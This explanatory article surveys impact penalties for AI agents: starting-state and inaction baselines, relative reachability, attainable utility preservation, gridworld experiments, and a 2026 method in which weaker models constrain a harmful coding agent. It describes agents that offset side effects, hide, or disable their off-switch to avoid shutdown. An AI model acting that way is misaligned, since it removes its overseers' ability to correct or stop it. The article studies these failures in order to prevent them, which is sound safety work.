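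| Baseline | Vase in the baseline | Penalty for saving the vase | Penalty for letting it break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Intact | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction | Broken | 1 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It gives the sensible answer here, but it penalises changes that the agent did not cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The person cannot un-eat the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away to avoid the penalty for an irreversible change.

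The inaction baseline is the world as if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop them. But suppose the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty applies at every step while the vase stays intact. The agent can collect the reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

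*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for just that step, to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still intact a moment later. Both papers therefore also simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

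All inaction baselines rely on the assumption that doing nothing is a reasonable standard. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill if the agent did nothing and crashed.

### A penalty with billions of variables

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is an early proposal that makes the choice of features explicit. It gives an AI system the utility U = u − μR, where u is its task, R is the penalty and μ is a weight. The baseline is the world in which the system never starts. Let X be the event that the start signal reaches the system. The signal would pass through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so X would have a small chance of not happening.

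A complete description of the world includes whether the system is running, so no complete description is possible both with and without X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore coarse-grain the world. They describe it only by a list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a possible set of values for the whole list, the penalty is

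R = the maximum over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

The designers want millions or even billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that the system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They have to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the system is on, such as its own electricity consumption.

Adding irrelevant variables can weaken this penalty. Suppose the only variable is whether a stock market rises, which has a probability of 0.5 without the system and 0.9 with it, so that R is 0.4. Now add ten coin flips that the system does not affect. Each market outcome splits into 1,024 equally likely ones, and R falls to about 0.0004. The designers could compensate by raising μ, or they could sum the differences over all outcomes instead of taking the largest, in which case the coin flips would have no effect. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum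 as one possible choice.

They also suggest measuring how much X changes the expected value of many utility functions, including rough versions of what people might want. Turner and colleagues later developed a similar approach.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' measure is based on which states the agent could still reach. They define R(x; y), the reachability of y from x, as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 1 and nothing is random, R(x; y) is 1 when y is reachable and 0 when it is not. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set of states S:

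d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In their example, a room has two vases, so there are four states. If both vases are intact, all four are reachable. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states and gives a penalty of 2/4. Breaking both leaves one and gives a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the baseline is still reachable, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

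The formula has no list of features, but it does average over states, so it matters how finely the designer distinguishes them. Suppose a room has one vase, which is intact or broken, and one box, which is free or stuck in a corner. The agent can't repair the vase or free the box. We can split some of the states by distinguishing ten flower arrangements in an intact vase, or ten positions of a free box. The agent can change the arrangement or position whenever it likes. With γ = 1, the penalties are:

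| Description | Number of states | Break the vase | Jam the box | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and box only | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| With ten flower arrangements | 22 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| With ten box positions | 22 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Breaking the vase is worse in one of the detailed descriptions and jamming the box is worse in the other. Merging states can also hide a side effect. If the description does not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.

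Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others, and suggest weighting the states using human feedback. The ten flower arrangements could then share the weight of a single state. For very large sets of states, they suggest scoring how close the agent can get to each state, but this requires a measure of similarity between states.

### Attainable utility preservation

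Turner and colleagues replace the target states with auxiliary goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could expect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's new reward is R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference.

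They argue that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one that the designers should have specified. Penalising changes in a range of abilities may therefore protect the agent's ability to achieve that goal, even if nobody knows what it is.

The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it hides. Hiding leaves it with more abilities than doing nothing would, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also discourage desirable changes.

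### What the gridworld experiments tested

Both groups used gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour. In the box test, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal, and the shortest route jammed the box in a corner. The results for relative reachability with discounting were:

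| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

The failures in the sushi and vase tests come from the baseline, because the features and the measure of difference are the same throughout. The box test shows a problem with the measure of difference. The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the baseline is still reachable, scored 0 with every baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for pushing the box in any direction, so the agent had no reason to avoid the corner.

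Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight β for each test using a performance score that the agent could not see. Designers would rarely have such a score for a real task.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, which tested whether the agent would jam a crate, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a passing pallet. Attainable utility preservation with a planning agent passed all five tests. The other versions each failed at least one:

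- With the starting state as baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled its off-switch.
- With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back.
- With a penalty only for decreases, it disabled its off-switch.
- A version that learned without planning also disabled its off-switch.

The last failure shows why delayed effects matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

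Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards in these experiments, but found that five were enough. They interpret this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals are linked, since otherwise a designer would need a huge number of random goals to get one resembling "don't have side effects". When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Doing so would have ended the episode and all the agent's other abilities with it, so the penalty would have outweighed the reward of 1.

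These experiments compared baselines, measures of difference and settings such as λ, but kept each gridworld's set of states fixed. They therefore give no evidence about what would happen if a designer described the same world in more or less detail.

### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

Alexander Turner later argued that an event's impact on someone depends mainly on how much it changes their ability to achieve their goals, rather than on how much it changes the world. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change, but it would not matter to anyone. A $20,000 bonus seems just as important to someone who knows nothing about atoms as to someone who does. Turner concluded that impact does not depend on what a person thinks the world is made of.

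We can test this with the vase and the box. Suppose the agent is very patient, so that its ability to achieve a goal is the reward of the best state it can reach. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of n states has an average reward of n/(n + 1). The average loss of ability per goal, before scaling, is then:

| Description | Break the vase, random goals | Jam the box, random goals | Break the vase, fixed goals | Jam the box, fixed goals |
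|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and box only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With ten flower arrangements | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With ten box positions | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the goals are fixed as having an intact vase and having a free box, splitting the states makes no difference, as Turner's argument implies. When the goals are random rewards assigned to states, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the ranking still depends on how the states are described, because each extra state is another chance of a high reward.

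But someone has to choose the fixed auxiliary goals. If three goals require an intact vase and one requires a free box, the penalties become 0.75 for the vase and 0.25 for the box. Swapping the number of goals swaps the penalties. Attainable utility preservation can therefore stop the penalty from depending on how finely a designer describes the states, but the penalty then depends on the auxiliary goals. Turner also accepts that the description must be able to represent what people care about. If it does not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, no goal can depend on the difference.

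Turner's stronger reply is that the aim is to prevent catastrophes, not every broken vase. An agent that takes over the world becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so the exact choice of goals should matter less. The example of the vase and the box gives some support to a similar point about lost options. Breaking the vase and jamming the box always gets a larger penalty than doing either alone, because it rules out everything that either action would. The description matters when two actions rule out different things.

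Stuart Armstrong thinks that a useful impact penalty needs some information about human preferences, but not all of it. In his example, a robot can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can easily replace it. If the water has a special balance of salts for an industrial process, replacing it is difficult. If it is the last bathwater of someone's late husband, nothing can replace it. The physical event is the same in each case, so a penalty that uses no information about people would be the same in all three.

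Victoria Krakovna said on the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. In the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor predicts that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that could not detect molecules would ignore these arrangements, but it might also miss poisonous gas. Limiting what the agent can perceive is therefore another imperfect choice of features.

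The same contributor does not think that an impact measure has to be independent of human values. A measure that depends on them would still be useful if it were easier to design than a full account of what people want, and choosing a broad set of auxiliary goals may be easier. The starting state of the world may also provide information about what people want, since they have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher quoted in the discussion, expects a strong trade-off between usefulness on one side and safety and independence from human values on the other.

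### Other difficulties and proposed replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys the problems with all these designs. One example is a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose that two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases 10 kg of toxic waste and the other 100 kg of oxygen. The toxic reaction gets the smaller penalty. Scaling the penalty up or down does not help, because the toxic reaction still releases less mass. The designer could measure toxicity instead, but would first have to know that toxicity matters.

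Very detailed features also cause problems in chaotic environments, where almost any action eventually changes almost everything, so the agent may do nothing. Coarser features, such as total sales instead of each customer's purchases, can help. But Lindner and colleagues note that small actions can affect even coarse features such as the weather, and that an advanced agent might replace its features with more detailed ones to predict better.

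They take another reply from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of two exact courses of events. In their example, an AI system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. If the system could not have predicted the result, the probabilities hardly change and the penalty is small. But a contributor to the LessWrong discussion warns that ignoring unpredictable effects could encourage an agent to cause them deliberately.

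Other problems come from the baseline. Offsetting is sometimes desirable. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, it should close the door before the wind knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with simulated futures, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. Krakovna and others later proposed allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent while its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to avoid being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion.

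One proposal is to use a causal graph instead to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent should not undo effects of completing its task, such as a full fridge after shopping, but may undo other changes, such as an open door. Which changes it may undo again depends on the choice of variables. If a single node for "state of the house" covers both the fridge and the door, that node is an effect of the shopping, so the agent may not close the door.

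Choosing the penalty's weight is also a problem. Designers could start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent becomes useful. This seemed to work in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. However, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of weights that make the agent useful but not dangerous could be very narrow, or might not exist. A designer who lowers the weight in steps could skip a narrow range entirely.

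### Later work

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation also produced conservative behaviour in more complicated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die. Naiff and Goel reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* (2023) and still considered a formal definition of low impact elusive.

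*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scores, which can come from smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty's weight rises after an undesirable outcome and falls after an acceptable one. If the agent causes no harm once the weight is high enough, adjusting the weight this way provably keeps the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes at or below a chosen target.

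In one experiment, weaker models constrained a stronger coding agent that was trying to cause harm. The method addresses how to choose a weight, but the designers still have to choose the scores. If a harmful action gets the same value as the baseline action on every score, the penalty is zero at any weight.
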